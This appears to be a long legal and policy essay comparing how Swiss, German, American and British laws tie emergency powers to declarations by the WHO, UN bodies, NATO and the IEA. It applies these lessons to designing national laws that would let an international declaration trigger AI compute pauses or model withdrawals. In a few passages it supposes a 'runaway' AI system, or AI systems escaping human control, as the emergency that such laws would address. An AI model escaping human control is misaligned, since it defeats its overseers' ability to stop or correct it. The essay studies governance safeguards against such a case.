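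The American health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, one day after the WHO. This was the fastest of the three national declarations, and it was made under a statute that does not require a WHO declaration. The three cases suggest that officials' willingness to declare an emergency mattered more in early 2020 than what their statutes said about the WHO. However, three countries are too few to show that clauses linking national powers to WHO declarations are useless, and an early declaration did not guarantee a good response.

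### Influence without a link clause

The WHO can affect national emergency law even when no clause in that law gives effect to its decisions. During the West African Ebola epidemic, it recommended that the heads of government of affected countries "declare a national emergency" (Villarreal, 2020, *Public Health Emergencies and Constitutionalism Before COVID-19*). The WHO did not specify which kind of emergency, and it could not compel them to declare one. Villarreal still considers the recommendation significant, because declaring an emergency is often thought to be among the central powers of a sovereign state.

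*Pandemic* (2021) notes that in March 2020 several governments' emergency declarations cited the WHO's description of COVID-19 as a pandemic. The American president's proclamation of 13 March was one of them. Political pressure from such statements works best when leaders are already frightened and looking for a justification. It is a poor substitute for an activation law because nobody can know beforehand which governments will respond, or with what powers.

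Identical declarations can also have different effects in different legal systems. Mexico and the United States both declared national emergencies in the 2009 flu pandemic, but Villarreal finds that the legal consequences differed, partly because their constitutional traditions differ. Members of a coalition that wanted a coordinated AI response would therefore need to agree on who declares the emergency and what each national law would do.

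### Emergencies that activated nothing

The WHO declared four PHEICs between the start of 2016, when Switzerland's Epidemics Act took effect, and September 2022. Only COVID-19 led to a special situation in Switzerland. The Zika emergency of 2016 did not, because the mosquito that could spread the virus was uncommon there. The Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not either, because such outbreaks tend to remain regional. Althaus and colleagues think the government was right in both cases.

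If every PHEIC had automatically created a special situation, three of the four would have given the Federal Council powers it did not need. Those three outbreaks were real and serious where they occurred, but they posed little danger to most people in Switzerland. The condition that an emergency must threaten the country excluded them with almost no downside.

A local-risk condition would probably be less useful for AI, because a copied model can run almost anywhere, while a mosquito-borne virus can spread only where the mosquito is present. Fewer AI emergencies would leave a given country unaffected, and the government could take too long to determine whether its country was safe. It might be better to presume that a declared emergency threatens the country and let the government set the measures aside if it could show otherwise.

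The mpox emergency that the WHO declared on 23 July 2022 came closer to meeting the Swiss conditions for a special situation, but Althaus and colleagues concluded that it did not meet them. By 6 September, Switzerland had 481 confirmed infections, relatively many by international standards, but the number of new infections had stabilised and the disease was mainly spreading among men who have sex with men. Switzerland's main difficulty was getting vaccine. The vaccine was not licensed in Switzerland, the legal basis for buying and using it was unclear, and the manufacturer supplied only national governments, while the cantons were responsible for most of the response. On 24 August, 32 days after the WHO's declaration, the Federal Council decided to buy the vaccine centrally.

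A special situation might not have helped, because buying an unlicensed vaccine is not among the four kinds of measure that Article 6 allows. Any activation law with a fixed list has this problem, because the people who write it may guess wrong about what a future emergency will require. For example, an AI law might provide only for shutting down data centres when the urgent need is to get a security patch to thousands of hospitals.

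The United States declared its own mpox emergency on 4 August 2022, twelve days after the WHO, but the health secretary made that decision. Germany did not declare an epidemic situation for mpox in 2022. Neither Switzerland nor Germany is known to have used its clause on WHO declarations for the mpox emergency of 2024.

### How Switzerland is changing its clause

The Swiss government has spent several years revising the Epidemics Act in light of COVID-19. Its proposals are informative because few other countries have had such a link clause during a severe emergency and then reconsidered it.

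Althaus and colleagues wanted clearer criteria for moving between the three situations. One criterion was the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. To stop an outbreak from growing in such a population, health authorities have to prevent at least a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of transmissions. That fraction is half at an R₀ of 2, and containment becomes steadily harder above that. The researchers therefore proposed an R₀ of 2 as a rough threshold for a heightened risk of spread, to be combined with evidence of serious harm to health, the economy or society.

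Their rule would have helped in 2020, though not immediately. Estimates of R₀ were above the threshold by the end of January, but estimates of how deadly the disease was came in mid-February. The government decided against numerical thresholds. BAG's 2023 consultation draft, *Vernehmlassung zur Teilrevision des Epidemiengesetzes*, instead lists factors to consider, such as increased mortality and the risk of overloading the health system.

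The same draft keeps the WHO route but narrows it. The present Act requires the emergency to pose a danger to public health in Switzerland, while the draft would require a "special" danger. The Federal Council would also have to formally establish the special situation after hearing the cantons and the responsible parliamentary committees. It would have to hear both again before ordering measures, whereas the present Act requires it to consult only the cantons at that stage. These changes would make it clearer who decides and when, but could also slow the decision.

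To compensate, the draft would require the authorities to start work earlier. As soon as a special situation threatened, the national government and the cantons would have to prepare their crisis organisations, disease monitoring, public communication and spare capacity. They would also have to hold joint exercises in normal times. Similarly, under an activation law for AI, a low-tier declaration could require ministries and computing companies to staff their emergency desks and check their contact lists, while the national government still decided whether to restrict anything.

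In 2022, Swiss parliamentary oversight committees suggested that the Federal Council examine whether a special situation should automatically determine which crisis bodies take charge. The Council rejected the idea because it is often unclear at the start of a crisis which offices will need to be involved. This is a fair objection to fixing the whole organisation in advance, but a weaker one to naming a single official who takes charge for the first day and can hand over later. Naming such an official would be enough to prevent a request like that of 24 February 2020 from going unanswered.

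The Swiss government sent its bill to parliament on 20 August 2025, according to SAMW / FMH's *Prävention und Behandlung übertragbarer Krankheiten* (2026), a guide for Swiss doctors. The Council of States, the upper chamber, was due to take it up on 22 September 2026. In its advice for that session, the conference of cantonal health directors welcomed the plan for the Federal Council to establish both the beginning and the end of a special situation (GDK 2026). It opposed a proposal to make the cantons maintain and pay for permanent reserve capacity in hospitals, partly because the cantons need to be able to move scarce staff to where they are most needed.

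## How tightly a law can be tied to an international decision

The Swiss and German health clauses leave politicians free to do nothing after a WHO declaration. In other fields, legislatures have written both tighter and looser link clauses, and one or two words often determine how tight the link is. The five examples below start with the one that leaves a government the least choice about whether to act.

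### Drugs: the official must act

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, of which Schedule I is the strictest. To add a drug, the Attorney General normally needs a scientific evaluation from the health department, has to make findings about abuse and danger, and must offer opponents a hearing. Under section 811(d)(1) of title 21 of the US Code, these steps are not required if treaties in effect on 27 October 1970 oblige the United States to control the drug. The Attorney General then "shall issue an order" controlling it. The implementing regulation, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, delegates this duty to the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

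The main drug control treaty is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. The WHO recommends changes to the treaty's lists, and the 53 member states of the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote on them. If a drug is added, the United States must control it even if it voted against the change, and the Attorney General can choose only which US schedule to put the drug in.

The DEA has used the clause repeatedly, though not always quickly. In March 2017 the Commission added two synthetic opioids, U-47700 and butyryl fentanyl, to the treaty's lists. The DEA issued its order thirteen months later, in April 2018. The delay probably did little harm, because temporary American bans already covered both drugs, but a duty with no deadline does little to ensure speed. Later in 2018 the DEA applied the clause to Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine made from cannabidiol. The health department saw no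 reason to control the drug other than the treaty, so the DEA placed it in Schedule V, the least restrictive schedule.

In 1978, the U.S. Congress wrote a looser procedure for a second treaty, the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances. When the UN gives notice that the treaty's lists may change, the health department must publish the notice and invite comments. The department's recommendation then binds the American representative in the negotiations. After a decision, the health secretary considers whether existing American controls are enough, and may have the State Department limit what the country accepts. The decision takes full effect after 180 days. If the normal American procedure would miss that deadline, the Attorney General must issue a temporary order under Schedule IV or V, whichever better meets the country's minimum obligations, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

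That temporary order is a useful model for AI because it meets the international deadline with a mild measure while officials finish the slower procedure. Pennington and Zorn (2023), in *The Controlled Substances Act*, object on constitutional grounds that the older, tighter clause gives too much power to an international body.

### Money laundering: the country's delegate must have agreed

Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(i), which Congress added after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American banks must make extra checks on accounts they hold for certain foreign banks. These include banks from any country that an intergovernmental group has designated as uncooperative in fighting money laundering, provided the United States belongs to the group and the US representative agreed with the designation. The American bank must scrutinise the account more closely, find out who owns the foreign bank if its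 shares are not publicly traded, and check whether other foreign banks are using the account.

The duty follows from the designation and the representative's agreement, without an order from any American official, so this clause can work faster than the drug clause. But its tie to the international decision is looser, because the government can prevent the duty from arising by telling its representative to disagree.

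The group Congress had in mind was the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. It listed 23 countries and territories as non-cooperative from 2000 onwards, but removed the last of them, Myanmar, in October 2006, before the Treasury finished its detailed rules for the extra checks in August 2007. The task force has since published new lists under other names, so somebody has to decide whether a country it now calls "high-risk" counts as "noncooperative" under the statute. An AI law should refer to the legal provision under which the international body acts, because the body may rename its declarations.

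A clause of this type also gives the delegate's vote legal effect at home. The law would have to specify whether an abstention counts as agreement and who may instruct the delegate if the vote takes place overnight.

### Alliances: the government approves and parliament can undo

Germany keeps some laws dormant for a military crisis, including laws that let the state assign people to essential jobs. Article 80a of the *Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2012), the country's constitution, sets out how to activate them. Normally the Bundestag must find by a two-thirds majority that a "state of tension" exists, or specifically approve the use of a law. Paragraph 3 adds a faster route, under which the laws may also apply on the basis of a decision by an international body within an alliance, in practice NATO, if the federal government approves. The government must end the measures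 if a majority of the Bundestag's members demand it.

The domestic route requires a Bundestag vote before any measures begin, but measures under the alliance route can begin without one and continue until the Bundestag votes against them. The alliance route could take only as long as a NATO meeting and a cabinet meeting. NATO decides by consensus, so the German government would have one chance to object at the NATO meeting.

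Germany has never used paragraph 3, even after NATO invoked its mutual-defence clause, Article 5, following the attacks of September 2001, so there is no practical evidence of how well it works. *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025), a Bundestag research note, explains that paragraph 3 does not let the government send troops abroad without parliament, but that alliance obligations seem to leave parliament little political room to refuse. Any parliamentary vote that comes after an international decision has this weakness, because members may be legally free to reject an AI measure but reluctant to do so once twenty allies have begun applying it.

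### Sanctions: the executive may act

Britain's United Nations Act 1946 applies when the Security Council calls on the government to carry out measures short of armed force. Ministers may then do whatever they consider "necessary or expedient" to apply those measures by making an Order in Council, which becomes law without a vote in Parliament but must be laid before it afterwards. Section 5 of the American United Nations Participation Act of 1945 similarly lets the president restrict trade and communications with foreign countries to the extent necessary to apply the Council's measures.

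Both clauses can work quickly. The Security Council imposed an embargo on Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and both governments had issued orders under these Acts by 9 August. The United States had frozen Iraqi assets under its own emergency law on the day of the invasion, without waiting for the Council.

The American response to sanctions on Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was slower. The Council imposed mandatory sanctions on 16 December 1966, and President Johnson issued his order 20 days later. In 1971 Congress passed a law that allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome despite the embargo, and kept the exception until 1977. The wording of section 5 was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how much the president and Congress wanted to act. Courts have since limited what ministers can do under the broad British wording, and Britain now makes most of its sanctions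 under a 2018 Act.

Some of these powers could already be used in an AI crisis. If the Security Council agreed, without a veto, to order states to stop providing computing services to a runaway system, British ministers could make an order the same day. The American power would be harder to use against a purely domestic data centre, because it mainly covers dealings with foreign countries and their nationals.

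### Oil: one ground among several

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Statutory Authority for an SPR Drawdown*, the government may draw down and sell emergency crude oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve only if the president finds that either a "severe energy supply interruption" or "obligations of the United States under the international energy program" require it. The program is the treaty that created the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974. An IEA decision gives the president a legal reason to sell, but the president can sell without one and has to make the finding even with one.

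The treaty is much tighter than the American statute. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1977) sets a timetable that starts when the IEA's staff find that members have lost, or will probably lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7% of their consumption. A committee must meet within 48 hours to check the data, and report within another 48. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, must then meet within 48 hours. The emergency measures go ahead unless a special majority votes within another 48 hours to stop, reduce or reschedule them. Each country then has 15 days to cut its consumption by 7% and start sharing oil with the others. The process takes at most 8 days to reach a decision and 23 days in total to put it into effect.

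The board's last 48 hours are a *cancellation window*, a fixed period in which a body can stop measures that will otherwise proceed or have already begun. A minority that wants the measures can prevail if its opponents lack the votes to cancel them. To guard against inaction by the staff, the treaty also lets any member request a finding and take the matter to the committee if none comes within 72 hours.

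IEA members have never activated this compulsory system. They added flexible arrangements under which they agree on responses case by case, and IEA (2012) describes consultations that can finish within 24 hours. Members have since made six coordinated releases of oil, the first in 1991, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. Supply losses may have been below the 7% threshold in some of those crises, but governments also seem to prefer a response they can adjust over one that commits them to rationing. Similarly, if an AI emergency declaration automatically shut down data centres, delegates might avoid declaring an emergency and settle for a joint statement.

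The weak American clause has not kept the United States out of coordinated releases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Does the U.S. Government Use the Strategic Petroleum Reserve?* lists five emergency sales up to 2022, which match the IEA's first five releases. This doesn't show that the clause caused the sales, since the same crises gave presidents domestic reasons to sell.

### The oil release of 2026

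The sixth release is the largest in the IEA's history. The agency's director called an extraordinary meeting of member governments on 10 March 2026, after war in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The next day all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, according to Rigzone's *DOE Continues 'Swift Execution' of 172MM Barrel SPR Exchange*. The United States promised 172 million of them. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the members had agreed to a request from President Trump. A country that can persuade the international body to act gives up little control by responding to its decisions, but smaller members have less of this influence.

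The American contribution was a loan. Companies would borrow the oil and return it later with extra barrels, an arrangement some traders had mistaken for a sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Reiterates Oil Reserve Release Will Be in Form of an Exchange* (2026). The clause that mentions the international programme governs sales, and the department can lend oil under a separate power that needs no presidential finding. So the largest American contribution to an IEA release probably did not rely on that clause.

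The international decision to release oil took about a day, but delivery was unfinished after seven months, so a tighter link clause would have saved almost no time. Bud's Offshore Energy calculated in *172 million barrel withdrawal* (2026) that by 27 March, 16 days after the announcement, the American reserve had released 378,000 barrels, or 0.22% of the promised amount. Abnett and Hansen reported in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (2026) that on 7 October, with diesel at record prices in many markets, members agreed to speed up the release and put diesel first. A week later they had released about 330 million barrels and still had about 100 million to go, because some countries had raised their contributions, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

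### A specimen clause

A link clause for AI could be a single sentence:

> If the Council declares a Tier 2 AI emergency, the Minister must, within 12 hours, order companies to withdraw the AI systems named in the declaration.

Like the drug law, this creates a duty to act, but it adds a deadline, which that law lacks. Small changes would tie it more or less tightly to the international decision.

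| Change to the wording | Effect | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "the Minister must, within 12 hours, order companies to" with "companies must, within 12 hours," | No national official has to do anything | None of the five without a further condition |
| After "emergency", add "and this country's delegate voted for it" | The delegate can prevent the duty from arising | Money laundering |
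| Replace "must" with "may, with the Cabinet's approval and until parliament objects," | The government decides, and parliament can end the measure | German alliance clause |
| Replace "must" with "may" | The minister can wait or do nothing | UN sanctions |
| Replace "If the Council declares a Tier 2 AI emergency" with "If a Council declaration or a serious national danger requires it", and "must" with "may" | The declaration is one of two reasons for acting | American oil reserve |

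If a law says a minister "must" order companies to act, a minister who refuses breaks the law, but the companies have no order to obey until the minister signs one. Somebody would have to go to court to force the minister to sign, and the AI system would keep running in the meantime. If the law places the duty directly on the companies, they have to comply even when the minister is undecided or can't be reached.

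### Automatic, confirmed and voted tiers

One law can tie some measures to the declaration more tightly than others. A sensible first tier would start automatically and impose only light duties, such as reporting large computing jobs and keeping records of what AI systems have done. The minister could have 24 hours to cancel these duties if the declaration was an obvious mistake. Companies would start reporting in the meantime, so a mistaken declaration would waste some staff time.

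Access restrictions could form a second tier that needs national confirmation. The law would give the minister a set number of hours to confirm or refuse. It would also have to specify what happens if the minister does neither, because officials sometimes leave an urgent request unanswered, as the Swiss health office did in February 2020. Treating silence as refusal could leave a dangerous model running because of a missed telephone call, while treating it as consent would reduce the confirmation requirement to a chance to cancel. One compromise is to pass the decision to a named deputy after six hours, and to treat silence from both as consent to a restriction of at most three days.

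The law could require a vote in parliament for a long compute pause, since it would cost more and affect many companies that had done nothing wrong. Parliaments rarely assemble within hours, so the law might let the minister order a short pause that would lapse after, say, five days unless parliament voted to continue it. For milder shortages, the American oil statute lets the president release oil on weaker grounds, but only up to 30 million barrels and for no more than 60 days. An AI law could likewise accept weaker evidence for a measure strictly limited in size and length.

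Dividing the measures this way should also make the declaring body less hesitant to act. Delegates can vote for a Tier 1 declaration on early, uncertain evidence if they know it will start only reporting. How much should take effect automatically depends on how much harm delay and false alarms would cause.

### Fixed and moving references

A link clause relies on a definition of an emergency in an international text, and that definition may change. A *fixed reference* adopts the text as it stood on a particular date, while a *moving reference* also adopts later amendments.

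The American drug clause covers only treaties in effect on 27 October 1970, but the UN Commission can keep adding drugs to the lists under those treaties. Because the set of treaties is fixed, the 1971 convention needed its own provisions. The DEA's regulation gives a different date, 1 May 1971. The mismatch has been harmless because the 1971 convention did not come into force until 1976, but a treaty that took effect between the two dates could have led to long legal disputes over whether the clause covered it.

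The oil statute defines the international energy programme as the 1974 agreement, including only those amendments that add a member country or make technical or clerical corrections. If the other members rewrote the 7% trigger, the new version would not count in American law until Congress changed the definition. The members have not changed the trigger so far, and the text in Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022) keeps both it and the 48-hour steps.

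Suppose a country passes an activation law in 2027 that covers AI systems escaping human control, and in 2029 the declaring body widens its definition of an emergency to include large disinformation campaigns. If the law uses a moving reference, which follows the current definition, the country's access restrictions could now apply to a chatbot that spreads political falsehoods, though its parliament never voted for that. A fixed reference, which keeps the 2027 definition, would prevent this, but the country would also miss any improvement to the original test, such as a better measure of how far a model had spread. Its courts might also have to decide whether a declaration made under the 2029 definition would have met the 2027 one.

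The best arrangement is probably to let changes to technical annexes, such as computing thresholds and the format of reports, take effect in national law automatically, but to give parliament 60 days to object before any change to the definition of an emergency, or to who may vote on one, takes effect. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2001) drew a similar line for alliances when it held that the government may develop an alliance without a new parliamentary vote, but only within the limits of parliament's original consent.

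Even a moving reference should cover only amendments "in force for this country". Without those words, an emergency category that the government had rejected could activate the law. The United States, for example, has rejected the WHO's "pandemic emergency" category.

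## Constitutional limits on letting an outside body start emergency powers

A legislature can pass a law that takes effect only if something happens later. A drought law might ban garden watering once a reservoir falls below a stated level, and the legislature would still have made that law. An AI emergency is harder to identify than a low water level, so someone has to judge whether one has begun. Under an activation law, that decision may fall to a group of foreign officials whom the country's voters didn't choose and its courts can't summon. The United States, Britain and Germany set different limits on giving them that role.

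### American law: who may find the fact

In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the founding American case on conditional laws, the Supreme Court held that Congress could revive its own law conditionally. In 1810, Britain and France were both interfering with American trade. Congress provided that if either country stopped, the president would proclaim the fact, and an expired trade ban would revive against the other unless it also stopped within three months. President Madison proclaimed that France had stopped, and customs officers later seized British cargo from the brig *Aurora*. The cargo's owner argued that Congress had given a president's proclamation the force of law, but the Court upheld the arrangement. Madison had relied on a misleading assurance in a letter from the French foreign minister, and French officials went on seizing American ships.

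Two tariff cases developed the rule. *Field v. Clark* (1892) upheld a law that let in sugar, coffee and hides free of duty but told the president to suspend the exemption for countries whose own tariffs he found unfair. The Court reasoned that he was only finding the fact on which Congress's decision depended. *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) went further, upholding a law that let the president adjust tariff rates to equalise American and foreign production costs. The Court held that Congress only had to give him an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is still the test.

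On these cases, an AI law would be fairly safe if Congress defined the emergency and an American official decided whether one existed. The president made that decision in all three, so they don't settle whether a foreign body could. Two cases about private groups suggest that outsiders can help decide when Congress's rules take effect but can't write the rules. In 1939 the Court upheld compulsory tobacco inspection that could begin at a market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for it. Three years earlier it had struck down a law that let most coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. An AI declaration that specified which systems to shut down and when would fall somewhere between these two cases.

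The closest case involving an international body is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided in 2006 by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned new production of the pesticide methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, except for critical uses that the treaty's members approved at their meetings. American law let the Environmental Protection Agency grant exemptions that were consistent with the Protocol. In March 2004 the members approved 8,942 tonnes of critical uses for the United States, including 7,659 tonnes of new production, and said that countries should take existing stocks into account. The agency allowed the full amounts, though American stocks were apparently as large as the whole allocation. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued.

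The court held that the members' decisions were not "law" that a federal court could enforce. The judges warned that if they were, Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or let that body amend a treaty without the Senate. They gave the example of a fuel-saving treaty whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and thought nobody would say that the agreement had changed American law. A week after the ruling, Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) observed that commentators were very interested in the constitutional warning. The warning was not part of the holding, because the judges read the statute in a way that avoided the constitutional question. One of the three, Harry Edwards, wrote separately to stress how narrow the ruling was.

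An AI statute that only told officials to act "consistently with" an international agreement would probably fail in the same way. The clause linking the statute to the declaration has to state explicitly that a declaration changes people's legal duties. Unfortunately, a court could then no longer avoid the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly, and would have to decide whether Congress may let an outside body's declaration change those duties.

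Congress has already tied a statute to an international body's future decisions. Its definition of the Montreal Protocol includes "adjustments", which are changes to the phase-out timetable that the members can adopt without each country ratifying them. The court did not decide whether this moving reference is constitutional, because both sides agreed that the decisions on critical uses were not adjustments. For methyl bromide itself, Congress used a fixed reference and told the agency to be no stricter than the timetable in force on 21 October 1998.

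### Delegation and emergency powers since 2025

American courts discuss the limits on delegation much more than they enforce them. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much power only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review* comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court reviewed a law that let the commission collect money from telecommunications companies to subsidise service, along with the commission's use of a private company to work out the figures. The justices upheld both arrangements by six votes to three. They found that Congress had given enough guidance and that the commission kept ultimate authority over the company, according to the Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Federal Communications Commission, et al., Petitioners v. Consumers' Research, et al*.

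Under the commission's rules, the company's figures took effect if the commission did nothing for 14 days. This supports the use of a cancellation window, because it suggests that an American authority can keep control by having a real chance to say no. The comparison is limited because the commission supervised the company and could correct its work, whereas an American official could only refuse to apply a foreign council's declaration at home. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the Court's precedents do not prevent it from striking down a delegation in future.

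The U.S. Supreme Court has meanwhile become stricter about vague grants of power, and Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, suggests this is a likely reason it left the older test alone. The Court applied this stricter approach to an emergency law in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a largely foreign threat and then "regulate" imports, among other things. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on nearly all imports. The Court held, again by six to three, that the Act gives no power to impose tariffs. Three of the six also relied on the *major questions doctrine*, under which Congress must speak clearly to hand over a power of great economic and political importance, and they saw no exception for emergency laws. The other three reached the same result by reading the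 Act's words in the ordinary way.

The tariff case doesn't directly decide what an AI law could do, because it concerned a tax and a compute pause isn't one. But Chief Justice Roberts's opinion also cited the Court's earlier refusal to read a workplace safety law as authorising a vaccine mandate for 84 million people, which is a closer parallel. A law that allowed "all necessary measures" after an international declaration would invite the same objection, even if the declaration were valid. Congress should specify the pause in the law, including the computing threshold, the kinds of work covered and the maximum duration.

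Roberts was also troubled that a president could gain the claimed powers by making a declaration, and that only a veto-proof majority in Congress could then restrain them. Under a 1983 ruling, Congress can cancel executive action only by passing a law, which the president may veto. The German alliance clause, which lets a majority of the Bundestag end measures, therefore wouldn't work in the United States. The measures would instead have to lapse unless Congress renewed them.

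### Britain: Parliament has to say it

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so they usually ask whether Parliament authorised what ministers did. The leading case on international decisions is the UK Supreme Court's *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010), known as *Ahmed*. Ministers had used the United Nations Act 1946 to make an order that automatically froze the assets of anyone on a Security Council committee's list of people associated with al-Qaida and the Taliban.

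In September 2005 the committee added Hani El Sayed Sabaei Youssef, an Egyptian living in Britain, to its list at the request of a state that the court papers don't identify. The British government later decided that his listing was no longer appropriate, and in June 2009 it asked the committee to remove him. The committee worked by consensus and several members weren't ready to agree, so British law kept his assets frozen even though the British government opposed his listing. Britain had itself asked the committee to list another man, Mohammed al-Ghabra. The Foreign Office then wrote to tell him that the resulting measures were binding on every UN member. Neither man could challenge his listing before an independent judge.

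According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, six of the seven justices quashed the automatic freeze, and all seven quashed a separate order that let the Treasury freeze assets on reasonable suspicion. Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, held that ministers could not use the 1946 Act's general words, "necessary or expedient", to override basic rights, here the rights to use one's property and to go to court. The 1946 debates were about sanctions against aggressive states, and nobody suggested then that ministers would use the Act against individuals at home. He also objected that ministers had helped make the resolutions they now claimed unlimited discretion to apply. Lord Brown, who dissented on the automatic freeze, replied that its faults came from the UN resolutions and that an Act of Parliament would have the same faults.

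Lord Brown's point shows that the ruling barely limits Parliament. Parliament could even pass an Act that expressly placed duties on companies as soon as a foreign council declared an AI emergency. Judges could declare the Act incompatible with human rights, but it would stay in force. An order under the 1946 Act is a much weaker legal basis, especially for measures that seriously affect individuals.

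A court could also strike down a defective clause during an emergency. After the UK Supreme Court refused to delay the effect of its judgment against the terrorism orders, Parliament had to rush through an Act restoring them, which became law two weeks after the ruling. An AI emergency could be over in two weeks, so a similar gap could leave the government without a valid order for all of it.

### Germany: how much parliament wrote itself

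Germany has already had a kind of activation law, triggered by domestic infection counts. In April 2021 the Bundestag passed the "federal emergency brake". Once a district's seven-day total of new infections had stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row, the statute itself imposed a night curfew and limits on meeting people there, without an official having to order them. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) upheld both measures but warned that extensive curfews are conceivable only in situations of extreme danger. German law can therefore allow even severe measures to activate automatically, but whether a foreign body may trigger them remains an open question.

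Germany's Federal Constitutional Court is suspicious of laws that refer to another body's rules as they change over time. In one decision, the court explained that such references are not forbidden outright, but that they shift lawmaking power in a hidden way and that it may apply an especially strict test to them.

A German dispute over health workers shows how the test works. From March 2022, staff in hospitals and care homes had to prove that they were vaccinated or had recovered from COVID-19. For what counted as proof, the statute referred to a government ordinance, which referred to the websites of two federal agencies. In January, one agency had cut the period for which recovery counted from about six months to 90 days by editing its website. In February, the Federal Constitutional Court expressed doubts about this two-stage reference but let the rule take effect. Parliament then wrote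 the requirements into the statute, with effect from 19 March, as the court later recorded. In April, the court upheld the original version too, finding the delegation narrow and clear enough, according to Schubert's *Die Einrichtungsbezogene Impfpflicht*. Both agencies were German and supervised by ministers, so the court would be less likely to accept a foreign council that could change an AI duty by editing its definitions.

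Delegating power to a German minister is easier. The Act must specify the content, purpose and extent of the power, and more severe measures require more detail. In a 2016 case about beef labels, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that parliament may take account of the need for speed, which is typical when a ministry applies supranational rules. But it struck down the criminal penalty because the Act had let the ministry decide which breaches of European rules were crimes. In a later food case, the court took into account that industrial food producers can be expected to know their field. AI developers and cloud companies can be expected to know theirs at least as well. A German AI law could therefore give a minister a fairly flexible power to restrict a model, but the Act itself should define any crimes.

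Article 24 of the constitution, which lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by statute, is probably the safest basis for a declaration that binds companies directly. A loose coalition of states, such as the signatories of the Paris Call, might not count as an international organisation.

### What a national confirmation repairs

The table gives a rough judgment of how three grades of link clause would fare.

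| Link clause | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declaration itself binds companies | Untested and open to serious challenge | Valid if an Act says so expressly | Possible, probably through a transfer of powers under Article 24 |
| The minister must issue an order | The drug law is a precedent, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it | Valid if an Act says so expressly | Probably valid if the Act narrowly defines the order |
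| The minister decides whether to confirm | Probably valid if Congress spells out the powers | Valid if the Act clearly grants the powers | Probably valid if the Act fixes their content, purpose and extent |

Confirmation helps in all three countries because it puts a national official in the position Madison held in 1810. The legislature has set the condition, and an official accountable at home decides whether it is met, using the foreign declaration as evidence. Confirmation also gives a domestic court a decision to review. In *Ahmed*, challenging the Treasury's decision would have been pointless because the only relevant fact was that the man's name was on the list.

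Having a minister check only that the declaration is genuine adds little constitutional protection. The Act should require a short finding, such as "The Minister is satisfied that the system named in the declaration poses a serious risk to this country." A duty officer with delegated authority could read the declaring body's evidence and make that finding within an hour. That delay is worth accepting to remove the most serious constitutional doubt, particularly when the declaring body may have spent days reaching its decision.

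Ministers' confirmation of a declaration doesn't fix a vague grant of power. It also isn't a safeguard when the government sought the declaration itself, as Britain sought al-Ghabra's listing, because the ministers who confirm it are the ones who asked for it. Only a parliamentary vote or an early expiry date can check them.

### The sovereignty objection

Many people would oppose a tight link clause even if every court upheld it. In an emergency, somebody has to decide whose losses to accept. A compute pause might stop a runaway model, but it might also disable a hospital's diagnostic software, bankrupt a young company and give a rival country several months' lead. Voters can remove a minister who gets this wrong but not the members of a foreign council, most of whom answer to other electorates and some of whom don't answer to any electorate.

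Villarreal notes that no body above the state can completely displace national decisions about emergencies, and that some constitutions require a legislature or court to validate a government's emergency. An automatic clause could let a vote by an international council start powers that a country's own president can't start alone. The legislature's consent doesn't fully solve this, because members who pass the law in 2027 can't know who will sit on the council in 2035 or what they will want. Even Heath, who treats international emergency powers as here to stay, thinks international law lacks adequate means to justify or limit them. A Canadian judge quoted in *Ahmed* said of the UN list, "The accuser is also the judge." A state that asked for an emergency declaration against a rival's model would likewise have a vote on it.

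The United States has acted on this objection. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO, citing its handling of COVID-19 and its failure to show independence from the political influence of member states. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026, a year after formal notice. In July 2025 his administration also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, arguing that they would infringe American sovereignty. A body whose declarations stopped data centres would face much stronger resistance than the WHO, which mostly gives advice.

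The effect of withdrawal on a link clause depends on how Congress or the agency wrote the clause. The American quarantine definition stayed in place after the United States withdrew from the WHO, so WHO declarations still had legal effect under American rules even though the country no longer had a say in the organization. That does little harm in the quarantine rules, but it would be absurd in a compute pause. The link in the money-laundering clause depends on American membership, so it would end on the day the country left. The link in the drug clause depends on whether the treaty still obliges the United States to control the drug.

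Leaving the body is the extreme case. More often, a state will stay but think a particular declaration is wrong, as Britain did in Youssef's case.

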